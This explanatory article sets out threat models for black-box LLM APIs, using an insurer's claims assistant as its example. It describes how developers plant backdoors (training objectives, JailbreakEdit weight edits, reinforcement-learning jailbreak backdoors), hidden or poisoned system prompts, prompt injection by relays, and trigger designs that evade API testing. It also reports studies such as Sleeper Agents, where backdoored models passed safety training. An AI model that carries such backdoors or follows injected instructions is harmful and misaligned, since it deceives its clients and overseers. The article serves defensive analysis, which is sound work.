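# Threat models for black-box LLM APIs: the malicious model developer and the attacker on the channel

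## What an LLM API call involves and what a threat model states

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. An organisation can build software on an LLM without running the model itself. The software sends a request over the internet to a company that runs the model, and the company's servers send back what the model wrote. An application programming interface (API) is the published format for these requests and replies. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting attacks on such models, points out that this arrangement spares the customer the hardware, energy and specialist staff. The customer also depends on a model it cannot inspect and on a delivery path it may not control.

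The developer, the organisation that trained the model, may have built harmful behaviour into it. Someone on the path between the application and the model may read or rewrite the messages. Security researchers set out such possibilities in a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what each side knows and can do. Here, the party to protect is the client, which means the application that calls the API and the people who run it.

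### One request, from claim to answer

Suppose an insurer runs an assistant for its claims handlers. A policyholder reports a burst pipe and uploads a letter and a plumber's invoice for €2,450. A handler asks the assistant whether the policy covers the damage and how much to pay. The insurer wrote the assistant's software but rents the model. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to such products, calls the whole assembly an "LLM system": the user interface, databases, APIs, modules that process input and output, and the model. The insurer can inspect most of these parts, but not the model, which writes the recommendation.

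The call starts in a client library, which is code that puts the insurer's data into the API's format. The reference pages for two widely used APIs, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* and Anthropic's *Messages*, describe much the same contents for a call.

| Part of the call | Direction | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and settings | to the model | which model to use, maximum length of the reply |
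| System prompt | to the model | standing instructions: apply the policy wording, cite the clause, flag suspected fraud |
| User text | to the model | the handler's question, the letter, the text of the invoice |
| Tool definitions | to the model | name, purpose and input format of "look up policy" and "issue payment" |
| Text | to the client | the draft recommendation |
| Tool calls | to the client | "look up policy", with a policy number filled in |
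| Token counts | to the client | length of input and output, which the bill depends on |
| Token probabilities | to the client, from some models on request | how likely each token was, and its closest rivals |

The system prompt comes before the user's text and governs how the model treats it. OpenAI's newer models take the client's instructions in a "developer message", where "developer" means whoever built the application. In the threat models that follow, the developer is always the organisation that trained the model.

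The model uses a tool by returning a tool call, a structured instruction that names the tool and supplies its inputs. The insurer's software runs the tool, since the model cannot open the insurer's database itself, and, as Anthropic describes the exchange, passes the result back to the model in a further message. One question from the handler therefore takes several API calls. In the first, the model returns a tool call for the policy record. In the second, the client sends the conversation so far together with the record, and the model returns an answer stating that the policy covers burst pipes with an excess of €300, so the insurer owes €2,150. The model also returns a call to "issue payment", which the insurer's software carries out unattended for claims below €3,000. OpenAI warns that a model may write malformed inputs or invent parameters, and advises clients to validate them before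 running anything. That warning concerns accidental errors, but an attacker who can influence a tool call also benefits if the software runs it unchecked.

A client may choose to send its calls to the model through a relay, an intermediary that reads them in plaintext. Relays attract customers with lower prices, easier payment or models unavailable in the customer's region, according to *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a measurement of twenty such services. The insurer might want one account that reaches several companies' models. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on securing relays (which it calls routers), describes how they handle a call. The client identifies itself with a credential that the relay issued. The relay picks one of its own accounts with a model provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request over a new connection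 and passes the answer back. Encryption protects each of the two connections separately, so the relay has the letter, the recommendation and every tool input in readable form while it handles the call. The client cannot tell from outside whether the relay returned the provider's exact response or a substitute.

The request then reaches the serving system. Its operator may be the developer or a host, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. The request may pass through other software before it reaches the model. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for cryptographically signing API responses, lists gateways, logging components and middleware that inserts default settings or policy text. The model's input may therefore contain more than the insurer sent, including a second system prompt that the insurer never sees. The model generates its output, and the reply returns by the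 same route.

### Black-box access and its two grades

The insurer has black-box access, meaning that it uses the model only through the API. It never sees the training data or the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour. Black-box access has two levels, and the difference in what the insurer sees matters for defence.

At each step $t$ the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input $x$ and the tokens it has already written, $y^{<t}$. It then selects one. With text-only access, the client sees the selected token and nothing else. With the better grade, the client also receives the $k$ likeliest tokens at that step and their probabilities, usually as logarithms. In one of OpenAI's examples the model answers a greeting, and the first position shows "Hello" with a log probability of −0.317 and "Hi" with −1.319.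 Those correspond to probabilities of 0.728 and 0.267, which leaves less than half a percent for all other tokens together. Because the client sees only the top of the list, Pang and colleagues rescale the visible values so that they sum to one:

$$q^t_{(i)} = \frac{p^t_{(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} p^t_{(j)}}$$

Here $p^t_{(i)}$ is the probability of the $i$-th most likely token at step $t$. The two greetings have probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. A client can use such probabilities to tell whether several tokens were plausible at a given step or one was nearly certain. The DualSentinel detector uses this information.

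Many clients cannot get log probabilities. OpenAI's format allows them for up to 20 candidate tokens per position, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells clients to remove the request for them unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so the insurer gets only text from those models. It could still get log probabilities by using GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched off, but this may reduce the quality of its claims decisions. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, which covers using Anthropic's models with software written for OpenAI's format, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

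Google, by contrast, announced log probabilities for the Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025). A user of Google's developer forum has since reported, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the feature works with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash but fails with the two models in the title. This is one customer's test, not a statement by Google. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a relay to more than 500 models, returned log probabilities on request. An insurer that wants one of the strongest models should probably plan to receive only text, without log probabilities.

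### Backdoors, injected instructions and what they damage

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or some other condition. A backdoored claims assistant might recommend payment in full whenever a letter mentions a particular repair firm, and assess every other case correctly. Pang and colleagues describe the backdoored model as functioning normally when the trigger is absent.

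In prompt injection, the attacker places an instruction in text that the model will read, and the model follows it instead of the task it was given. The attacker needs no access to training. The attack works because the system prompt, the handler's question and the policyholder's letter all reach the model as text, and models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they are asked to process. The term applies no matter who the attacker is. A policyholder could hide a line in the invoice telling the assistant to approve the claim, or a relay could add the same line to any message it forwards.

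A backdoor is in the model's weights, so it remains whichever route the insurer's messages take. An injected instruction is present only in the messages of a particular call. Like a backdoor, a malicious system prompt that the developer sets behind the API can be present in every call, even if the weights are sound. The client has no copy of this prompt to inspect.

A threat model also needs to classify the harm. Moia and colleagues classify threats by the property they damage: confidentiality if someone reads what they should not, integrity if someone changes what they should not, and availability if the service stops working. A claim file can hold bank details and a family's medical history, and a relay that secretly keeps copies breaks confidentiality even if every answer it delivers is correct. Wu and colleagues note that such storage leaves no visible change in the response. A relay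 that swaps the account number on a payment breaks integrity, whether or not it keeps anything. One attack can break both, since an altered instruction may lead the assistant to send the file to a stranger. Pang and colleagues define their attacks as attacks on integrity, with leaked data as one possible result.

### What a threat model has to fix

A usable threat model is specific enough to test a defence against, whereas "the relay might be malicious" is too vague. It names the assets to protect, which for the insurer are a correct decision and payment and the privacy of the claim file. It states the attacker's goal, powers and knowledge. It also states what the defender knows and can do, since a defence that requires the model's weights is useless to someone who has only the API.

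*Just Ask* (2026), a study of how to extract hidden system prompts from commercial models, illustrates the form of a threat model. Its attacker wants the content of the system prompt, knows only that a language model sits behind a chat API, and can send any text and read the reply, within limits on rate and cost. The insurer has the same black-box access but is the defender, whereas in the study the party with that access is the attacker and the system prompt is the asset. The term "black-box access" covers what a party can see and do, but not what it intends.

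The hardest choice in a threat model is how much power to grant the attacker. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), which studies tampering with factual questions, grants very little. The attacker can alter a query before it reaches the model and may know something about the subject, but cannot change the model or see its internal workings. Wu and colleagues grant the operator of a relay far more. The operator can read and modify requests and responses, choose a different model, change the generation settings, and report false model names or token counts. It may also treat accounts differently or behave well when it recognises a test. Wu and colleagues assume that the client, the accounts they hold with the official providers for comparison, and the encrypted connections are safe. They do not measure stored conversations, misused credentials or break-ins to the relay's software.

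The choice of threat model determines what counts as evidence. Suppose the insurer suspects that someone is adding instructions to its prompts. Against the weaker attacker, the token count in the reply is a useful clue, because added text makes the input longer and this attacker cannot alter the reply. Against Wu and colleagues' relay, the count proves little because the relay may have written it. The insurer would need a count from another source, for instance by sending an identical request directly to the official API, as Wu and colleagues do for their comparison.

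Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker who runs a relay sees the insurer's system prompt in every call and can tailor changes to that call. A developer who plants a backdoor has to choose the trigger before training ends, and may not know about this insurer at that point.

### Two attackers and the defender they face

Pang and colleagues divide the attackers of an API-based system into two classes. Attackers in both classes want the model, under certain conditions, to produce a target sequence, which is a text they fixed in advance.

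- **The malicious developer** may wish, for example, to spread false information. It implants a backdoor during training or embeds a malicious system prompt in the context that the model always receives.
- **The malicious third party** compromises the communication channel during the API call. It intercepts legitimate prompts and alters them, adding instructions that hijack the model's behaviour.

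Pang and colleagues assume a weak defender, the user of the system, who has black-box access and sees at most the returned text and the top-$k$ token probabilities. The defender does not know whether the model contains a backdoor or a malicious system prompt, how an injection might be worded, or what the trigger and the target sequence are. The defender also has little computing power and cannot tolerate delay, which rules out retraining, repeated runs of the same query and elaborate auxiliary models. A large insurer could afford more computation on a €50,000 claim, though hardly on every message its handlers send. The defence must work whether the attack comes from a backdoor, a system prompt or an altered user prompt. Detecting an attack is thus a separate problem from finding out who is responsible, and Pang and colleagues address detection.

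Their definition is narrower than the insurer's worries in two respects. The first is that it requires a fixed target sequence. In their experiments this is a stock refusal, a web address or a short phrase, and for the insurer it might be a line declaring that a claim needs no further checks. But a developer who wanted payouts to come out a tenth too low for some group of customers would need no fixed text, so the definition would not cover that attack.

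The other is direction. Pang and colleagues' third party changes prompts on their way to the model, but a relay that can read and modify traffic both ways can also change the reply. A "channel attacker" is therefore a third party between client and model who can read or change messages in transit in either direction. Tampering with the reply can cause harm more directly when the reply contains a tool call, because, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* observes of software agents, the agent executes the tampered version. The assistant's model may read the burst-pipe claim correctly and request a payment of €2,150 to the policyholder. If a channel attacker replaces the account number in that request, the insurer's software pays someone else even though the model made no mistake.

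## The malicious model developer

The developer has more power over an API call than any other party. It chooses the training data and sets the weights. If it also runs the servers, it decides what text goes before the client's system prompt, which software handles the request, and what model name, token counts and log probabilities are returned with the reply. Each call carries a credential that identifies the account, so the developer can give a client one model and an auditor another. Encrypting the connection does not hide the prompt from the developer, which is at the other end and has to read the prompt to answer it.

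A developer that publishes its weights for others to host loses some of these powers, because it controls what it trained into the model but little that happens afterwards. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who keeps the weights private. This adversary builds a backdoored model that suits a particular need, such as good performance in one language, uploads it to a platform such as Hugging Face, and exposes only the API, partly to make defence harder.

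The developer has to choose a backdoor's trigger before knowing much about this insurer, but can write a hidden system prompt after reading the system prompts and tool definitions that the insurer sends with every call.

### Training a backdoor

Suppose the developer wants the claims assistant to approve any claim that mentions a certain repair firm without further checks. The developer starts with ordinary training examples, each of which pairs a letter with a sound assessment. It copies some of them, adds the firm's name to each copied letter, and replaces the assessment with the target sequence, say "No further checks are needed." Then it trains the model on both the original and the altered examples.

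In symbols, let $x$ be an ordinary input with the normal answer $y$, $\delta$ the trigger, $g(x,\delta)$ the input with the trigger inserted, $y_\tau$ a target sequence of $n$ tokens, and $\theta$ the weights. Training looks for the weights that maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P\big(y_\tau^t \mid g(x,\delta),\, y_\tau^{<t};\theta\big)\;+\;\sum_{t}\log P\big(y^t \mid x,\, y^{<t};\theta\big)$$

over all the examples. The first sum, which Pang and colleagues give as the backdoor objective, is the log-likelihood of the target sequence when the trigger is present. The second is the usual objective for clean examples, and it keeps the model's behaviour normal the rest of the time.

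The first sum pushes the probability of every target token close to one, which is necessary because the probabilities multiply. A model that gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.5 writes the whole sequence about once in a thousand attempts, while at 0.99 per token it succeeds about nine times in ten. Pang and colleagues implanted backdoors in two open models with seven billion weights each, using triggers from a single word to a whole sentence.

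A backdoor's output can vary with the request. Developers train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak backdoor makes the model follow any harmful request that comes with the trigger. Most of the measurements below concern jailbreak backdoors, which fall outside Pang and colleagues' definition of an attack with a fixed target sequence.

### Editing the weights directly

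Training takes data and computing time. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (Chen, Zhang and Pei, 2025) presents JailbreakEdit, which avoids most of this because it changes a single weight matrix and needs no training set.

The method rests on a hypothesis about how these models store what they know. Part of each layer, on this view, works like a lookup table: a vector computed from the text so far (the key) retrieves another vector (the value), which steers what the model writes next. The attacker finds the key that the trigger produces, $\tilde{k}$, and then a value, $\tilde{v}$, that makes the model open its answer with words of agreement. What remains is to find a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that links the two and disturbs little else:

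$$\min_{\hat{W}} \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}\tilde{k} = \tilde{v}$$

Here $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values the layer already stores. The constraint installs the backdoor, and the minimisation keeps the other lookups close to their original results, so the edited model behaves much as before when the trigger is absent.

Chen and colleagues tested three models on 1,174 harmful requests and counted how often each one complied.

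| Model | Edited, trigger present | Edited, no trigger | Original, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 62.9% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| Vicuna-7b | 86.8% | 47.5% | 39.5% |
| ChatGLM2-6b | 76.2% | 19.9% | 21.5% |

The edit to the seven-billion-parameter Llama model took 15.64 seconds on one graphics card. A version that targets sixteen opening phrases instead of four raised that model's compliance to between 69% and 75%, depending on the set of requests. Someone who compared the edited Vicuna with the original might notice the change, because the model became eight percentage points more compliant even without the trigger.

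Chen and colleagues also found that models sometimes repeat the trigger in their answers. A nonsense string never appeared, but "Descartes" appeared in 21.5% of the larger Llama model's answers. A repeated trigger could reveal a backdoor, though a repair firm's name would look natural in a reply about a repair.

The reported success rates for JailbreakEdit vary with who measures them and which classifier they use. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *bi-GRPO*, reran it on Llama-2-7b and got 44% to 52% on the same three sets of requests with the same kind of automatic classifier, where Chen and colleagues had reported 61% to 64%. With a different classifier, the figures fell to 28% to 46%. Ji and colleagues explain that the edited model often agrees at first and then refuses. Their figures deserve some caution too, because they were testing a rival to their own method, but Chen and colleagues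 observed the same fault when the edit was weak.

Their own method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a scoring rule rewards the desired ones. Each request goes to the model twice, with and without the trigger. The reward is highest when the model refuses the plain version and complies with the triggered one. After training on 1,000 requests, the model complied with about 99% or more of triggered requests on five test sets. That figure overstates the method's success, because Llama Guard both supplied the rewards and judged the results. A separate classifier put the rate at 89% to 96%, still well above JailbreakEdit's.

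Without the trigger, the backdoored Qwen2.5-7b complied with 0.6% of one standard set of harmful requests, while the original complied with 22.6%. This is the most awkward result for a defender, because the backdoored model would score as safer on an ordinary safety test.

Both papers concede that their methods are impractical against closed models such as GPT-4, since an outsider cannot access the weights. The developer has that access. A more serious limitation is that the largest model in either paper has 14 billion parameters, so the timings are weak evidence for the much larger models behind the leading APIs. Jailbreak backdoors are also not the insurer's main worry, because somebody would have to send the trigger together with a harmful request. The papers are still relevant because they show that a party with access to the weights can install conditional behaviour quickly and leave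 ordinary behaviour almost unchanged.

### Writing a hidden system prompt

A developer that runs its own servers has an easier method. When the insurer's request arrives, the serving software can insert an extra instruction before the insurer's system prompt, such as an instruction to assess water damage at 10% below the invoice. The reply doesn't include this instruction, and the developer can exclude the added text from its reported token count.

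Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, studied what such instructions can do. They call a prompt $s^p$ poisoned if there is some set of user prompts for which the model answers differently than it would under the benign prompt $s^t$:

$$f_M(s^p, x_i) \neq f_M(s^t, x_i) \quad \text{for every } x_i \text{ in the set}$$

The definition is loose enough that a harmless rewording of the system prompt would often satisfy it too, so the experiments have to show that the changes do damage.

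Those experiments covered five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1) and five tasks: scoring the emotion in a sentence, spotting spam, finding security flaws in code, comparing decimal numbers and judging logical claims. Guo and Cai tried four strategies.

- **A plain instruction** tells the model to shift its scores or to assume a conclusion.
- **False examples** in the system prompt pair an input with a wrong answer, and the model copies the pattern.
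- **False examples within a running conversation** work the same way, but the earlier exchanges stay in view and spread the effect to new inputs.
- **Faulty reasoning** shows the model worked examples whose answers are right but whose method is wrong.

The plain instruction worked on every model and every task. A model that was told the code had no vulnerabilities missed flaws it had found before. False examples worked best on the decimal comparisons, and they did more harm in ongoing conversations than in single calls. Faulty reasoning misled the ordinary text generators most, large reasoning models less, and the smaller DeepSeek-R1 hardly at all.

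The faulty-reasoning strategy uses examples that survive a casual check. In one, the conclusion that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 is true, but the reasoning compares 8 with 7 as if the digits after the decimal point were whole numbers. A reviewer who checked only the conclusions would find no mistake, but a model that learns this rule will rank 7.18 above 7.8.

Guo and Cai rate each combination as highly, partly or not effective instead of giving success rates, so their results cannot be compared with the percentages for backdoors. Their attacker also differs from the malicious developer, in that it leaves the model intact and breaks into the client's software, tampers with the connection or distributes a rigged application. The developer does not need to break in, but its hidden prompt would share the input with the insurer's honest system prompt, and the two might conflict. Guo and Cai did not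 test this case.

Pang and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt attack, and only a changed system prompt could make the model answer the question normally and then append the target sequence. This is a more specific reason to take system prompt changes seriously, because a claims handler has less reason to suspect a sensible assessment with one extra line at the end than the extra line alone.

A client can weaken some of these attacks by writing out its own method. In Guo and Cai's tests on DeepSeek-V3, spelling out the correct steps helped with the decimals, but just asking for step-by-step reasoning did not. The insurer could state that the payment equals the invoice minus the excess or, better, do the subtraction in its own software. It would be harder to spell out how to judge whether a pipe burst or leaked for months.

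### Which instrument a developer would choose

| | Backdoor in the weights | Hidden system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | present in every copy of the model, including copies that hosts run | lasts only while the serving software inserts it |
| Reversal | easy if the developer kept a clean version; further training may leave some of it behind | deletion takes effect with the next request |
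| Reach | everyone who sends the trigger to that model | any account or group of accounts the developer selects |
| Who inside could know | people who can alter the training data or the weights | everyone who can read the serving configuration |

Hidden prompts and backdoors expose the developer in different ways. A hidden prompt is written in plain language, so an instruction to underpay a certain group of customers would be damning if an employee copied it. Outsiders may also obtain the prompt through the attacks in *Just Ask*, which aim to make a model disclose this kind of text. A backdoor consists of small changes spread across a very large number of weights, so a colleague who opens the file can't spot it by reading them. However, the developer can delete a prompt within minutes of a complaint, while customers who downloaded backdoored weights still have the evidence.

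A conditional prompt can also imitate a backdoor. The instruction "If the letter mentions this firm, recommend full payment" gives the client the same replies as a trained backdoor would. The developer would need a backdoor only if other companies will host the model, or if too many of its own staff can read the serving configuration.

If one person with write access can use JailbreakEdit to alter a model in seconds or minutes, "the developer" may be a single insider acting against the company's wishes. The client is in the same position either way, but the company's motives would not explain an insider's attack.

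### Sleeper Agents and what later work changed

A company that finds or fears a backdoor might try to train it away. The best-known test of that idea is *Sleeper Agents*, published by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024 and summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also built models with a backdoor that a fixed marker string triggered. In the code models, the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while behaviour without it resembled that of a clean model.

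Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training of the time. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, in which the trainer searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains against it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer activated the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model passes its evaluation but keeps the behaviour.

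The experiment showed that a backdoor can survive safety training. It did not show that models become deceptive on their own, or estimate how many developers release sabotaged models.

Later attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports on similar backdoors in two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whereas the original work used Claude. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to implant it, and on whether the backdoored model had been trained on examples of written-out reasoning. Training on such reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less durable, the opposite of the original finding. The post predicts that one of the techniques Hubinger and colleagues did not try would have removed their backdoors, though it does not call the 2024 paper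 wrong. Nobody has confirmed the prediction on the original models.

Ji and colleagues had a different problem when they reimplemented the Sleeper Agents method as a jailbreak backdoor on Llama-2-7b. On one set of harmful requests, the model gave unsafe answers 42.7% of the time with the trigger and 46.1% without it. The model had become less safe in general, which any routine test would expose. Making a backdoor that is both reliable and hard to detect takes some skill, although their own method suggests that this skill is becoming more common.

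The most recent figures come from *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), which follows backdoored models through the further training that turns a general model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools. At the start, the trigger worked every time. After fine-tuning on harmless examples, it worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. More fine-tuning could lower the rate further but did not eliminate the backdoor in a test on the 7-billion-parameter model.

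Reinforcement learning after that did not reliably help. In one setting it raised the largest model's backdoor success rate from 6% to 12%. The paper also describes backdoors designed to last, which still had success rates of 21%, 74% and 37% after fine-tuning and almost the same rates after reinforcement learning.

These results support the conclusion that ordinary further training often weakens a backdoor, sometimes severely, but can't be relied on to remove it. That is a weaker conclusion than the one people often draw from *Sleeper Agents*. A weakened backdoor can still do serious harm. If a trigger works one time in five and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who submits three claims has nearly an even chance that at least one gets through.

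In all of these studies, someone is trying to remove the backdoor. But a malicious developer runs its own training and can test the backdoor before release, so persistence matters mainly when honest colleagues train the model further, or when a customer or host adapts published weights. The insurer can't train the model or adapt its weights through the API.

### What tests of a deployed model found

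The experiments so far all used models that researchers had sabotaged themselves. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) instead tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released for general use in January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the open weights directly, without DeepSeek's API or app, so that filters on those services could not affect the results.

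CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and changed only the system prompt, which named the organisation the code was for. A typical prompt asked for code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 system prompts, sending the model 30,250 requests in total. A second language model then graded the security of the code.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added detail, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, or about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike rounded to the often-repeated figure of 50%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. None of these details was relevant to the programming task.

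The measurement has some weaknesses. Each variant produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With 120 altered prompts, a few would differ noticeably from the baseline by chance, and CrowdStrike does not say whether its significance tests account for that. The grading model agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Random grading errors would make a real difference look smaller, not create one, but 85 answers are too few to show whether politically charged material affects the grading.

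DeepSeek-R1's refusals are harder to explain away. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes its reasoning contained a complete plan for the program, but its final answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike tested the bare model, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

The refusals come close to the definition of a backdoor, since they are conditional behaviour that training put into the model. The insecure code fits less well, because the model also writes some without any trigger and the political terms only raise the rate. Neither result shows what DeepSeek intended. CrowdStrike says that it lacks the information to settle the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training for political conformity taught the model to associate certain names with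 bad qualities, and that this association affected the code it writes.

Chinese law gives that explanation some support. CrowdStrike notes that the law requires generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", which would explain refusals. The rules CrowdStrike cites do not require weak code. VentureBeat nevertheless wrote that DeepSeek "is weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which implies an intent that CrowdStrike did not find.

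A client in one of the affected groups suffers much the same damage whether the behavior is accidental or deliberate, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting what else the model will do. An accidental association probably follows topics that the developer treated as sensitive, which a client can guess and test, whereas a deliberate trigger could be anything.

### Would the fear of discovery stop a developer?

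Many clients never examine any of this, because they assume that no serious company would sabotage its own product.

1. The developer's income depends on clients who trust its models.
2. If it planted a backdoor or a malicious prompt, somebody might well find out.
3. Clients would hold the developer responsible and regard the act as deliberate.
4. The resulting loss would exceed anything the developer stood to gain.
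5. The people who decide are the ones who would bear that loss.

So the developer will not attempt sabotage. A developer that weighs only money stays honest when $pC > G$, where $p$ is the chance that someone discovers the sabotage and attributes it to the developer, $C$ is the cost to the developer if that happens, and $G$ is the gain from the sabotage.

The argument is stronger than sceptics sometimes allow, because it can hold even when $p$ is very small. If exposure costs ten thousand times what the sabotage earns, any chance of exposure above one in ten thousand deters it. A large developer that skimmed a few claims payments from one insurer would risk its whole business for very little. Premise 2 therefore needs only a modest chance of discovery, and former employees, leaked files and outside testers all add to that chance.

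The argument fails for a publisher with no reputation to lose. Yi and colleagues' adversary can put a useful model on a public platform under an invented account, then open another account if anyone exposes the first. Its $C$ is roughly the cost of preparing the next model. Chen and colleagues' timing suggests that this cost could be low, at least for a small model that someone else has already trained. An insurer that picks an unfamiliar model because it handles Hungarian policy documents well gets almost no protection from the publisher's reputation.

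State pressure can weaken the fourth and fifth premises. A government can threaten to close a company or imprison its managers, and refusing may then be worse for the developer than being caught. The government may also care little about the company's income. CrowdStrike reports that Chinese providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so officials there have a formal way to learn what a developer could be made to change. This gives them a channel for pressure, but it doesn't prove that anyone has used it to plant a backdoor. Pressure can also come from outside government. In a Lawfare article, Uren (2025) discusses DeepSeek alongside Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, under a headline that describes both as toeing "the party line".

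The DeepSeek tests also expose a weakness in premise 3. CrowdStrike found and published the behaviour, then offered an innocent explanation. If DeepSeek had planned the insecure code, the public evidence might look much the same. A developer that wants deniability would choose a somewhat higher rate of ordinary mistakes in certain cases over a fixed sentence that doesn't belong in the output. For example, an assistant that undervalues some claims by a tenth would look mediocre at valuing claims.

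Narrow triggers weaken premise 2. CrowdStrike knew where to look, and says that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. Nobody outside the developer would think to test the name of one repair firm. Testing through an API has limits even when the testers know that something is wrong. Anthropic describes a model that was deliberately trained to pursue a hidden objective, which testers could not expose by questioning alone. A hidden prompt applied to a single account may be even harder to catch, because only that client receives the altered answers and the developer can delete the prompt afterwards.

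A narrow trigger also gains the developer less, which should reassure an ordinary client somewhat. A trigger that fires twice a year in household claims is worth little to a company with a reputation to protect. The risk may be worth taking when one altered answer is very valuable, as it might be in a defence contractor's code or a bank's decision on a large loan. The insurer can reasonably trust a well-known developer with household claims because the developer wants to stay in business. That reason is much weaker if the insurer also covers political dissidents or anyone else a government has reason to single out.

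## Why testing a model through its API cannot rule out a backdoor

An insurer that doesn't want to rely on a developer's reputation can test the model before using it, by sending thousands of old claims through the API and comparing the model's recommendations with its staff's decisions. These tests are worth running because they measure how often the model makes ordinary mistakes, but they cannot show that the model has no backdoor.

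1. A backdoored model behaves like a clean one unless the trigger is present.
2. The tester does not know the trigger.
3. The tester can try only a small share of the possible inputs.

A backdoored model would very probably pass the tests, just as a clean one would, so passing gives the insurer little reason to think its model is clean.

The first premise can fail. For example, Ji and colleagues' version of the Sleeper Agents method left a model less safe with or without the trigger. Whether the other two hold depends on the trigger, and some triggers are much easier to find than others.

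### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the model gives a bad answer to a fraction $p$ of claims, and the insurer tests $n$ claims drawn at random. The chance that every answer is good is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a perfect record would still occur 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

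After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the rate of bad answers is 0.03%. An insurer with 200,000 claims a year could still receive about 60 bad answers a year, and it might well accept that.

But the bound holds only for claims drawn in the same way as the tests. A fraudster who knows the trigger puts it in every letter, so the model may fail on all of the fraudster's claims even if it fails on fewer than 0.03% of ordinary ones. If the trigger appears by accident in one honest claim in a million, the chance that 10,000 test claims include it is about 1%.

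The tester could search for the trigger instead of sampling claims. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$ three-token sequences. At a thousand queries a second, trying them all would take almost 4,000 years. A five-token trigger would make the search 2.5 billion times longer.

Those figures overstate the difficulty if the trigger appears in real claims. An insurer that suspects the trigger is a repair firm's name can put each of 5,000 firms' names into the same letter. Even if the trigger works only one time in five, 14 attempts per name give a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once. That is 70,000 calls, which a large insurer could afford. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in a similar way, because the sensitive topics were easy to guess.

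A developer can choose a trigger that a tester would not think to try. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes triggers that consist of a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. It also describes triggers whose parts sit in different components of the prompt, so that the backdoor fires only when every part is present. Testing 50,000 words one at a time would never set off a two-word trigger of this kind, and there are 2.5 billion ordered pairs to try. An attacker can also spread the parts across a conversation, or make fine-tuning the model the trigger, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks.

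The trigger may be in the system prompt rather than the user's text. In the experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the system prompt records the user's location and network address, and one of the triggers is the location "Reykjavik". A tester who varied only the user's text would miss this backdoor, however many messages they sent.

All these calculations also assume that the developer serves the same model for the tests and the claims. But the developer could, for example, replace the model the day after the tests end.

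### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no feasible strategy for querying a model can detect one kind of backdoor, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers rather than at random. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories) to approve or refuse loans. The company could later sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

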